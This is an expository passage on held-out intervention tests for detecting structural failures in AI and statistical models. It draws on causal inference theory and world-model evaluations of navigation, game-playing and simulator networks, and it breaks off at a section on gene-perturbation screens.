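# Held-out intervention tests for structural failures in AI systems

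## What a held-out intervention test is and why a good fit cannot replace it

A held-out intervention test checks whether a predictive model correctly represents how a system works. The tester deliberately makes a change that played no part in building the model, then compares the model's response with the correct one. Such tests exist because a model can match ordinary data almost perfectly and still misrepresent how the parts of a system depend on one another. This error may be harmless while conditions stay the same, but make the predictions wrong as soon as someone intervenes.

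For example, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on turn-by-turn shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. Given new pairs of start and destination, it produced a drivable route between them 99% of the time. When the researchers forced detours by giving each turn a 1% chance of being replaced with another legal turn, that share fell to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%, although a way to the destination always remained.

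Anyone with an accurate street map could have found another route. A model's world model is its internal account of the states of some domain and the rules by which they change. Some researchers now include the response to intervention in the definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, requires a useful world model to predict how its environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together.

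### Four terms, and a straight line through a curve

Observational data are data that someone recorded without deliberately setting the variables, such as hospital files or weather logs. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system or its input, with the rest left as it was. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely. It represents a system as a set of equations, each of which determines one variable's value from other variables and outside influences. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged.

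Their example with two dice shows the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a player learns only the sum of the two dice and the difference between them. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. If the player instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the report doesn't change the dice, and the chance that the difference is 0 stays at one in six.

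A held-out intervention is one whose outcomes nobody used to train, tune or select the model under test. Selection counts as use because a modeller who fits twenty versions and keeps the one that best matches an experiment has used its outcomes, even if none of the versions was trained on them.

A structural failure is an error that arises because a model uses the wrong set of variables or relates them incorrectly. Better parameter estimates within the same structure would not remove it. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of faulty models in physics, uses "structural" in much the same way, for missing degrees of freedom, wrong functional relationships and incorrect causal structure.

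Curve fitting shows how structural failures differ from more familiar faults. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and all the data points have x between 0 and 1. Someone who fits a very flexible curve to five noisy points will fit the noise, which is overfitting. Someone who chooses the right form, y = ax², but has few points may estimate a as 1.3 when the true value is 1, which is a badly estimated parameter. Collecting more data fixes both faults.

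If we fit a straight line to a million evenly spread points, the best line has slope 1 and intercept −1/6, and more data from the same range will not change it. The line accounts for about 94% of the variation in y, which many analysts would call a good fit. But at x = 3, it gives 2.83 where the correct value is 9. If the data had come from x between 1 and 2, the best slope would have been 3, with an even better fit. The true relationship is not a straight line, so there is no true slope for more data to reveal, and only changing the model's structure can fix the error.

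### Two models with the same data and different answers

Even without an intervention, a careful analyst could see that the straight line is wrong, because the points bend away from it. But a model with the wrong structure can also fit the data perfectly, and two small systems are enough to show this.

In model A, X has mean 0 and variance 1, and X drives Y:

Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36.

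In model B the dependence runs the other way. Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and

X = 0.8Y + noise, again with variance 0.36.

The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent of the driving variable. Under A, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. Under B, the same calculation gives X a variance of 1, and the covariance is again 0.8. The means, variances and covariance determine a two-variable Gaussian distribution, so A and B have the same joint distribution. Data sampled from it therefore can't favour A or B, however many pairs of X and Y are collected.

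Both models also give the same average Y for any observed value of X. Among cases where X happens to be 2, that average is 1.6. Their predictions differ when someone sets X to 2. Under A, the equation for Y still holds, so Y averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Under B, the intervention deletes the equation for X and doesn't affect Y, which still averages 0.

A third system, model C, fits the same data. In it a hidden variable drives both X and Y, and neither affects the other.

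| System | Average Y after setting X to 2 | Average X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: X drives Y | 1.6 | 0 |
| B: Y drives X | 0 | 1.6 |
| C: a hidden variable drives both | 0 | 0 |

Setting X distinguishes A from the other two, but it cannot tell B from C. That takes a second intervention, on Y.

The Gaussian noise matters here. If the noise had another shape, the two linear systems would usually produce different patterns in the data. An analyst who already knew that the relation was linear, which the fit alone could not show, could use those patterns to tell the systems apart.

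### The causal hierarchy

The example is an instance of a general result. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns what one variable indicates about another in data collected without intervening, doing concerns what would happen if someone set a variable, and imagining concerns what would have happened in a particular past case had someone acted differently. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl states that purely observational information is not enough to answer questions about interventions.

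Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for every system of the kind described above, there is another with exactly the same observational distribution but different behaviour under some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) expresses the same finding as the statement that the map from a system's interventional behaviour to its observational distribution is never one-to-one. This result has no exceptions. The theorem that Bareinboim and colleagues are best known for holds only for almost all systems, because it also covers questions about what would have happened under different circumstances, and experiments settle those questions in exceptional systems, such as fully deterministic ones.

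Observed outcomes can differ from the results of an intervention by enough to reverse a conclusion. In a worked case from the same chapter, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with that symptom. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. A model that fitted the records perfectly would be right about patients treated in the usual way, but anyone who used it to justify treating the whole population would cause more deaths than if no one were treated.

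Observational data can still answer causal questions if the analyst knows how the parts of the system connect. In this example, the analyst would need to know in particular that doctors base their decisions on the symptom. The analyst could then compare patients separately within the group that has the symptom and the group that doesn't, and average the two results weighted by group size. This recovers the correct 25% from the records alone. Bareinboim and colleagues devote half their chapter to methods of this sort. All of them require an assumption about the structure, and when that assumption is itself in doubt, as it often is, somebody has to intervene.

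### Why a random test split does not help

Machine-learning developers already set aside a random part of their records, train the model on the rest and report its score on the part they held back. This score is a sound estimate of how the model will do on more data of the same sort, and it exposes memorisation. It cannot expose a model that fits the data but has the wrong structure, because the test records come from the same distribution as the training records.

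For data from system B, the best possible predictor of Y from X is 0.8 times X, with a mean squared error of 0.36 on a random test set. If someone then sets X to 2, the predictor gives 1.6, but the real Y scatters around 0, so the mean squared error is 3.56. A simple baseline is a crude predictor that a model must beat before its score counts as evidence. Here, a baseline that always answers 0 has an error of 1.00 after the intervention, so it does better than the predictor that was best on the test set.

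Nothing in ordinary training discourages a model from relying on features that merely accompany the right answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that has to recognise cars. If nearly all the cars in the photographs are on highways, the classifier can rely on the road and still score well on test photographs from the same collection, but its accuracy on other photographs can be arbitrarily poor.

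Stricter splits help with some of this. Vafa and colleagues let no pair of start and destination appear in both the training and test sets, which is harder than a random split of rides, and the network still passed. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues advise physicists to split by energy range or by experiment, so that the comparison tests the model's assumptions harder. Such a split tests whether a model extrapolates, but it would not have helped the official with the drug, because if doctors in every hospital prescribe by the same rule, a model trained on some hospitals will predict the others well. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every available test of fit while producing the right distributions through the wrong process.

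### Where the method comes from

Economists ran tests of this kind long before machine learning researchers took up the problem, because a policy is an intervention and governments want to forecast its effects before they spend the money. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a job-training programme whose effect had been measured in an experiment, and compared that result with the estimates various statistical techniques gave without the experiment. Such techniques typically need records of people who took part, so they cannot forecast the effect of a programme that nobody has tried.

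Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, went further and fitted their model without any data from families receiving the subsidy they were studying. The subsidy came from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The experiment randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Todd and Wolpin modelled how parents decide about births, schooling and child work, and estimated the model on the control families and on the treated families before payments began. In place of data on the subsidy, they used differences in children's wages between places, because a child in school gives up pay and a subsidy for attendance offsets that loss.

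The model predicted the attendance rate of treated children aged 12 to 15 to within one percentage point, for both girls and boys. It also predicted that the subsidy would raise attendance by 10.1 points for girls in the treated villages, inside the experiment's range of 7.9 to 10.3. For boys it predicted a rise of similar size, but the experiment found smaller effects that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. Among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school, its attendance prediction was 7 to 8 points too high, though the experiment measured the effect on that group imprecisely. The model was therefore accurate about the level of attendance but much less accurate about part of the subsidy's effect, and a tester who checked only the level would have missed this. Wolpin and Todd's *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), the version published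 in a journal three years later, summarises the outcome more simply, saying that the predicted impacts track the experimental ones.

Todd and Wolpin gave little weight to how well the model fitted its own data, because modellers commonly revise a model's form until it matches the sample, which makes the final match weak evidence. They are nearly as wary of forecasts that only extend a trend already built into the model, since rival models may all follow that trend.

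Holding out the treated families required assuming that money from a subsidy and money from a child's wages affect schooling decisions in the same way. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago instead used the treated families in estimation, which let them drop that assumption, but they could then no longer use those families for a held-out test.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its current name in machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different predictors with equally good scores on ordinary held-out data. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed. In one experiment, they built 1,000 versions of a formula that predicts pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so regularly that one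 can stand in for another, and each version used a different selection. All the versions did about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy varied widely on people outside that group, and a version's rank on the British data barely correlated with its rank there (0.135).

D'Amour and colleagues show that epidemic models can fit early case counts equally well yet predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. In a standard model of an outbreak, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 a day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But the first pair leads to a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, and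 the second to a peak of about 1.5%. An intervention that halved β would distinguish the two pairs much sooner than waiting for the peak would, because infections would hold steady under the first pair but shrink by nearly a fifth each day under the second.

The equations in that example are correct, but the estimates used in them are wrong. A failed intervention test therefore does not by itself prove a structural failure. The tester still has to check whether better estimates in the same equations would correct the prediction.

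D'Amour and colleagues use the phrase "structural failure mode" more narrowly, for cases where the training data favour a wrong cue so strongly that even the best-scoring predictor has to use it. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Structural failure, as defined earlier, is a fault in the finished model. It can come from data like these or from an arbitrary choice among predictors that scored the same.

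As a remedy, they recommend stress tests, which probe a model on specially designed inputs. Some of these tests are interventions in the full sense, because they alter a single input and check whether the output changes as it should.

### The steps of a test

1. State the claim. Write down which dependence the model is supposed to have right, and which result would count against it. "The network knows the streets" is too vague to fail. "After a forced detour the network still produces a drivable route" can fail.

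2. Choose the intervention. It has to be one for which the correct structure and the suspected wrong one give different answers, as setting X does for models A and B but not for B and C.

3. Hold out the outcomes. Keep them away from training, tuning and the choice between versions, and decide in advance which simple baseline the model has to beat.

4. Add controls. A manipulation check confirms that the intervention changed what it was meant to change. A placebo intervention has the same form as the real one but lacks the ingredient under test, so it shows how far the model reacts to any disturbance at all. Run enough trials to tell an effect from chance.

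5. Check for training exposure, which is whatever the model met in training that bears on the test, from similar tasks to descriptions of the test itself. Its bluntest form is contamination, where the test items or near copies of them were in the training data.

6. Search for the cause. If the model fails, change one factor at a time, in the test or in the training, until the failure goes away. If it passes, ask what else besides the right structure could have produced the pass.

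## Choosing interventions that can expose the suspected defect

An intervention can expose a defect only if the structure the model is supposed to have and a rival structure predict different outcomes, so the tester starts by writing down both structures. The rival should be one that could have produced the same good scores. Even a drastic change can't distinguish the two if they predict the same outcome.

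The taxi network is supposed to have learned a street map, but it may have learned only which turn usually comes next on the way to a given destination. Either would produce the same directions on an ordinary trip. They differ once the car leaves its usual route, because a map works from any intersection and the learned turn patterns may not.

With more than two candidates, the tester needs a way to rank the possible experiments. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) proposes one. The tester keeps every candidate that the evidence so far allows and works out what each predicts for every available intervention. The tester then runs the intervention with the largest disagreement between any two surviving candidates, minus a penalty for the intervention's cost, discards the candidates that the result contradicts, and repeats. The rule uses disagreement because nobody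 can compute a candidate's distance from the truth before running the experiment. If some affordable intervention always splits the survivors into two groups of similar size with clearly different predictions, the list shrinks fast, and ten even splits reduce a thousand candidates to one. If each experiment can rule out only a few, the tester may need almost as many experiments as there are candidates.

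Two candidates may predict the same average after an intervention but different spreads, and a tester who compares only averages will miss the difference. Comparing whole distributions would catch it, but takes far more data when there are many variables.

### A model that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues invented a game, cumulative Connect-4, to show how little an ordinary test can reveal. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room. A "model" that always gives each of the seven columns the same probability contains no information about the board.

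With 1,000 rows, all of this model's moves are legal unless a column is full. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. The model would therefore score nearly perfectly on a test that checks only whether its next move is legal.

Comparing an empty board with one that has a single disc in column 1 shows what a better test needs. The same sequences are legal on both for the next 999 moves. The boards can first differ on the thousandth move, because column 1 has room for 1,000 discs on the empty board but only 999 on the other. A tester who stops at 999 moves learns nothing about whether the model tells the two boards apart.

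### The boundary between two states

The game is a finite-state machine, which is a finite list of states with rules for which moves are legal in each state and where they lead. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that in the smallest machine for a given set of legal sequences, any two different states have some continuation that is legal from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the Myhill-Nerode interior. The Myhill-Nerode boundary consists of the continuations that are legal from only one of the two states and that end at the first move to make a difference.

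The interior can be enormous. For one pair of boards in the article by Vafa and colleagues, the shortest separating sequence has four moves, yet about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate the boards. Tests drawn from the interior can't show whether a model confuses the two states, so the article bases its scores on the boundary.

Their compression score checks whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. For taxi routes, where a state is a current intersection together with a destination, the procedure is as follows:

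1. Pick a state at random, and two different routes that lead to it.
2. Give the model the first route and sample 30 continuations, allowing only turns to which the model gives a probability above 1%.
3. Check whether every turn in those continuations also gets more than 1% after the second route.
4. Score the pair 0 if any turn fails the check, and 1 otherwise. The average over many pairs is the compression precision.

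In the language of interventions, this changes the history and leaves the state as it was, so the correct response is no change.

The distinction scores use two routes that lead to different states, so swapping one route for the other should change which continuations the model accepts in a particular way. The true boundary consists of continuations that are legal from the first state only, approximated for taxi routes with continuations of five turns. Distinction recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. The model's own boundary consists of continuations that it accepts after the first route only, and distinction precision is the share of those that are actually legal from the first state only.

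The equal-probability model shows why a tester needs both kinds of score. Its distinction recall is 0 for every pair of boards, but its compression precision is perfect because it treats all histories the same, including those that lead to the same state.

### The street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then applied the scores to networks trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths; noisy shortest paths, computed after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic; and random walks, which don't look for the quickest way.

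| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-turn test doesn't distinguish these networks. Looking inside them for the car's location doesn't help much either, because a simple classifier could read the current intersection from the numbers computed in each network's last layer in 91% to 99% of cases. The boundary scores differ widely and reveal a defect in the random-walk network. It distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but when two routes lead to the same state, it fails to recognise this in half the cases. The defect appeared only when Vafa and colleagues compared longer continuations. When they compared only the next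 turn after each pair of routes, this network's compression precision was 100%.

The scores for the other two networks are open to a fair objection. A network trained on shortest paths can be expected to give a legal but wasteful turn a probability near zero, and the scoring then counts that turn as one the network has classed as illegal. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) argue similarly that training on the next move in high-quality chess games gives a network no way to tell an illegal move from a bad one. They also object that the probability threshold is arbitrary. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and acceptance rules, but these don't separate illegal turns from wasteful ones either.

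Forced detours avoid this problem because any legal route that reaches the destination counts as a success. Vafa and colleagues tested all three networks this way. In one version, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and in another, with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. The table gives the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | Replacement turn | 0% detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
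|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths | lowest-ranked | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | lowest-ranked | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | lowest-ranked | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The shortest-path training routes average about 40 turns, so at a 1% detour rate, roughly a third of trips include at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount, so a single detour apparently invalidated most of the trips in which it occurred.

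The random-walk network's success with detours is less impressive than it looks, because its training routes were full of aimless turns and so already resembled detours. It also had about thirty times as many training routes as the shortest-path network and roughly seventeen times as many parameters. Size alone probably doesn't explain the success, since the noisy-path network was just as large and did worst, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of route type. The detours also barely exposed the defect that the compression score had found in this network, so a tester who used only detours, at rates of up to 50%, would have concluded that the network had learned the map.

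Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm added a nonexistent street only when it could not explain a route without one. The random-walk network's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors in routes based on a correct map.

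Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) replicated the shortest-paths result in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, finding a compression precision of 0.108, with 69.2% of routes valid at a 1% detour rate. They also tried to repair the defect by training networks to predict up to eight turns ahead while keeping the internal states for those predictions close to the ones on the true route. In their best version, the average similarity between internal states for two routes to the same place rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Behaviour improved far less, with compression precision reaching 0.143 and the share of valid routes under detours reaching 73.3%.

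### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between two existing networks for the board game Othello, one trained on tournament games and the other on computer-generated games. Both had done well on next-move tests. The tournament network's compression precision was 0.00 and its distinction recall was 0.27, against 0.98 and 1.00 for the other network. When the researchers randomly replaced 10% of moves with other legal moves, 5% of the tournament network's games stayed legal to the end, compared with 97% of the other network's. Tournament players avoid bad moves, so their games probably leave out much of what a network needs to learn the rules.

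The same article reports scores for eight language models that had to work out who sits where from statements about three people and three seats. A state is the set of seatings that the statements still allow, so two different lists of statements can leave the same state. The models solved between 77% and 100% of the puzzles whose statements left only one possible seating. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved them all. Yet its compression precision was 0.21. For most pairs of equivalent lists, it accepted some further statement after one list but rejected it after the other. Its distinction recall was 0.56. The best compression precision in the results table was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), although the article's text reports that no model exceeded 40%. All eight models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from these scores.

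### Aiming the intervention at the failure

Random detours are easy to generate but are often a weak test. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on chess games and had each play black against several kinds of opponent, all of which made only legal moves. The strongest opponent chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Others played at random or chose the move to which the network gave the lowest probability, as in the lowest-ranked detours.

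One network trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games against an opponent that played random moves, in 52% against one that played the least likely moves, and in 97% against the targeted opponent. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

A network trained on 16 million human games looked much sounder. In games that started from openings in the training data, random play made it fail only 11% of the time, and the targeted opponent just under 40%. Balogh and Jelasity then started games with 60 random legal moves, which produced positions unlike those in training, and the failure rates rose to 50% and 86%. They suggest that the network had appeared sound because its own strong, conventional moves kept returning the game to familiar positions.

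Testing longer games was also useful. The length of a game doesn't change how the pieces move, so a network that tracks the board should do as well in a long game as in a short one. Many of the networks became extremely unreliable beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

A targeted search has a narrower purpose than a random one. It can refute the claim that a network always follows the rules, since one illegal reply is enough. It doesn't measure how often the network would fail in ordinary play, and it requires access to the network's probabilities.

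### Plausible futures that ignore the action

Many world models predict what a robot or vehicle will observe after an action. Such a model is supposed to capture how the action shapes the future. An important alternative is a model that continues the scene plausibly but barely uses the action. Both can score well on recorded data, where objects mostly carry on as they were. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) call this defect counterfactual collapse. The model's imagined futures look right but fail to separate actions with different consequences. In a maze of identical corridors, for example, turning left and turning right produce nearly the same picture but leave the robot in different places.

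The natural test is to keep the history fixed, substitute another action, and compare the prediction with that action's actual outcome. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, recommends held-out substitutions of this kind.

Even such a substitution can fail to test the model if its effect doesn't appear in the model's input. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) copied the full state of a soft-object simulator and applied different force commands to the copies. After one step, 41.5% of the resulting image pairs were identical, even though the simulated particles had moved differently. No model that works from images could be expected to distinguish those pairs, so counting them as failures would attribute a limit of the camera to the model.

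Subramanian therefore looked at the 579 pairs with the most visible differences. The network predicts an encoded version of the next image, so Subramanian compared how far the prediction moved with how far the correct encoding moved. In two training runs, the median response was about 0.5% and 2% of the correct one in squared distance, or roughly 7% and 15% in ordinary distance. Shifting the network's encoded starting state by an equivalent amount changed its prediction 190 and 53 times as much in squared distance. The network could therefore respond to changes in its starting state, but it made very little use of the command.

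Zhou and Zhang measure the defect with a separability score, the probability that the model's imagined futures lie further apart for two action sequences with different outcomes than for two with the same outcome, so 0.5 is chance. Five standard kinds of world model scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on a maze task and a task of pushing hidden objects. Higher-scoring kinds also planned more successfully, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95, though five data points are weak evidence for a correlation. A model trained to separate outcomes scored 0.84 and 0.86. It succeeded 74.6% of the time at pushing, compared with 65.1% for the best standard model, and 78.9% of the time in the maze, compared with 67.3%. Unlike the standard models, it was trained with outcome labels from the simulator, which may explain part of the gain. Zhou and Zhang have not yet applied the score to large pretrained models.

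### Structures that the interventions leave undistinguished

All these tests depend on knowing the correct response. The boundary scores also require a finite-state machine that the tester can query, which Vafa and colleagues regard as the main limitation. Balogh and Jelasity's method needs only a way to check which moves are legal. For a living cell or the atmosphere, the tester has neither such a machine nor such a check, so they have to run real experiments and can run only some of the possible ones.

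Eslami proves that a perfect result on a limited set of interventions only narrows the candidate structures to those that agree with the true one on every intervention in the set. To single out one structure, every pair of candidates must differ measurably on at least one of those interventions. The proof also assumes that the true structure is among the candidates, and a wrong structure that nobody thought of may also pass.

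No intervention can detect some differences between models. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, gives an example with two models. Let U be a random disturbance with a bell-shaped distribution around 0. In the first model, actions a and b both lead to the outcome U. In the second, a leads to U and b leads to −U. Because the distribution is symmetric, each action on its own produces the same distribution of outcomes in both models, so no number of trials will distinguish the models. But if someone took action a and the outcome was 3, then under the same disturbance b would have led to 3 in the first model and −3 in the second.

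In Pearl's terms, this question is about imagining rather than doing. A tester with a simulator can answer it by replaying the same disturbance with the other action, which is rarely possible in the physical world. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that models trained on recorded transitions cannot answer such questions on their own, however much data they have. With the added assumption that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, the answer is approximately the observed outcome plus the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions. On four simulators, this method raised the share of variation explained by the predictions from 38–46% to 86–96%. In the example with U, both actions have an average outcome of 0, so the method would always give 3. That is correct for the first model but wrong for the second, where the assumption fails.

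So a model that passes every intervention test may still be wrong about whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident.

### What success under many interventions would imply

Passing one test rules out only the rivals that would have failed it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study what follows from passing a very large number of tests. Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. They prove that if the agent decides optimally under every intervention in a certain family, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff, including ones it doesn't observe.

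The family consists of local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable based only on its current value, for example by setting it to a constant, shifting it or switching yes and no. A mixture applies one of several such changes, each with a stated probability.

A simplified case shows how decisions can reveal a structure. An agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1 and wins if it is right. The tester announces that X will be set to 1 with probability p, and that otherwise Y will be set to 0. If setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability q, the overall chance that Y is 1 is p × q, so an optimal agent switches its bet from 0 to 1 when p × q passes one half. If the switch comes at p = 0.625, then q must be 0.8. The tester now repeats the procedure with X set to 0. If the switch comes at the same point, X has no effect on Y. If it comes elsewhere, X does have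 an effect, and the switching point gives its size. (If q is below one half, the tester has to mix in setting Y to 1 instead.)

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the environmental variables that determine its payoff, which fits labelling an image but not driving a car. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities, because if one decision were always right, the agent's choices would reveal nothing. The variables must include all common causes. The result holds for almost all environments. In one exception, X affects only the spread of Y while the payoff depends on Y's average, so no change to X alters the best decision.

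Real agents are not optimal, and Richens and Everitt extend the theorem to agents whose payoff is slightly below the best possible. The reconstructed causal model is then approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under such interventions.

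The theorem gives testers the best case for what a pass can show, but no practical test comes near its conditions, which require success under all mixtures of local interventions on all the relevant variables. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to have part of the causal model, but they don't prove how large a part. The theorem also shows only that this information can be recovered from the agent's decisions, not how the agent stores it.

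Route-finding falls outside the theorem, since every turn changes where the car is. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover tasks of this sort, for finite environments that the agent observes completely and whose rules don't change. Let n be the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

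√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of up to 101 steps, a true probability of one half can be recovered to within about 0.075. The bound tightens as the goals get longer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

Richens and colleagues prove that for agents that pursue only goals one step away, even perfect performance puts no limit on the error in the recovered probabilities. Similarly, the equal-probability Connect-4 player's next move was legal on more than 99% of boards, but this gave no evidence about whether it could tell one board from another.

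## Deciding what to hold out and what baseline to beat

After finding an intervention that would expose the suspected defect, the tester must decide how much the model may learn from similar interventions. The more the held-out intervention differs from the training interventions, the broader the claim a pass supports. The tester also needs a simple baseline suited to this difference, because almost any model can beat a baseline that is too weak.

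### Four degrees of novelty

Suppose a model has learned how several drugs affect blood pressure, from trials that tested each drug alone, at two doses, in middle-aged patients. A tester could hold out a third dose of one drug (a new strength), a drug that acts on a different part of the body from the others (a new target), two of the known drugs together (a new combination), or a known drug given to children (a new context).

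| What is new | What a pass supports | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The model has the right response curve near the tested strength | A straight line through the effects at known strengths |
| Target | The model can work out one target's effect from the effects of others | The average effect of the training targets |
| Combination | The model knows how these effects combine | The sum of the separate effects |
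| Context | The model separates what carries over from what depends on the context | The same intervention's average effect in known contexts |

A new intervention strength tests a model's structure mainly when it lies outside the range of the old ones. The straight line fitted earlier to y = x² is tolerable at any new x between 0 and 1 but badly wrong at 3. To predict the effect of intervening on a new target, a model needs information relating that target to the known ones, such as a description of what the drug binds to. Without that, it can do no better than predict the average. A new combination is a weak test if the separate effects add up, because a model that doesn't represent interactions will then pass.

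The four degrees are not a strict ranking by difficulty, since the effects of two familiar drugs that act independently are usually easier to predict than those of one unfamiliar drug. A tester can also change two things at once, for example by giving a new drug to children, but then can't tell from a failure which change caused it.

### Replaying a proposed mechanism

The test is cleanest in a synthetic system, where the tester knows the true mechanism. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) generates small systems of on-off variables. Some variables, the roots, get their values from outside, and a logical rule determines each of the others. A language model receives several tables, each recording what the system did while an intervention held certain variables at chosen values. The model must write a rule for every variable that isn't a root.

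A program sets the intervened variables to their assigned values, copies the roots, uses these rules to compute everything else, and compares the result with what the true system did. It does this for the interventions in the tables and for others that the language model never saw. Two rules that are written differently but always give the same answer get the same score.

Unseen interventions are needed to catch wrong rules that fit the tables. Suppose the true rule is that Y is on when A and B are both on. If the tables never show A on while B is off, the simpler rule "Y is on when A is on" also fits every row. An intervention that switches A on and B off exposes the error, because Y stays off.

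OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was tested on 250 problems that did not reveal the order in which the variables influence one another. It wrote rules that reproduced all the training interventions in 62.8% of the problems, but its rules also reproduced all the held-out interventions in only 29.2%. Fewer than half of the rules that fit the training interventions perfectly therefore passed the held-out test. GPT-5.4 is several releases old and worked without tools, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. But a conventional search program also fitted the training interventions in 99.6% of problems and reproduced every held-out one in only 62.0%, even though the data contained no noise and the program was searching for rules of the right form.

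Incomplete evidence explains part of this. In 100 of the problems, the tables showed on average 89% of the value combinations that could matter for each rule. Batzoglou added interventions until the tables covered every such combination and none of the alternatives found by the searches still fitted. Even then, language models did better when the problem stated the order of the variables, so missing evidence was not their only difficulty. GPT-5.4 usually found most of the dependencies but identified the complete set in only 28% of the hidden-order problems, and a single wrong dependency can spoil a replay.

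### Switching genes on and off

Living cells are a harder case because the correct response has to come from experiments. A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, and the amounts of RNA from all the genes make up the cell's expression profile. In a Perturb-seq screen, researchers use CRISPR tools to turn chosen genes up or down in a large pool of cells, usually one or two per cell, then measure the RNA in each cell separately. Biologists call these interventions perturbations.

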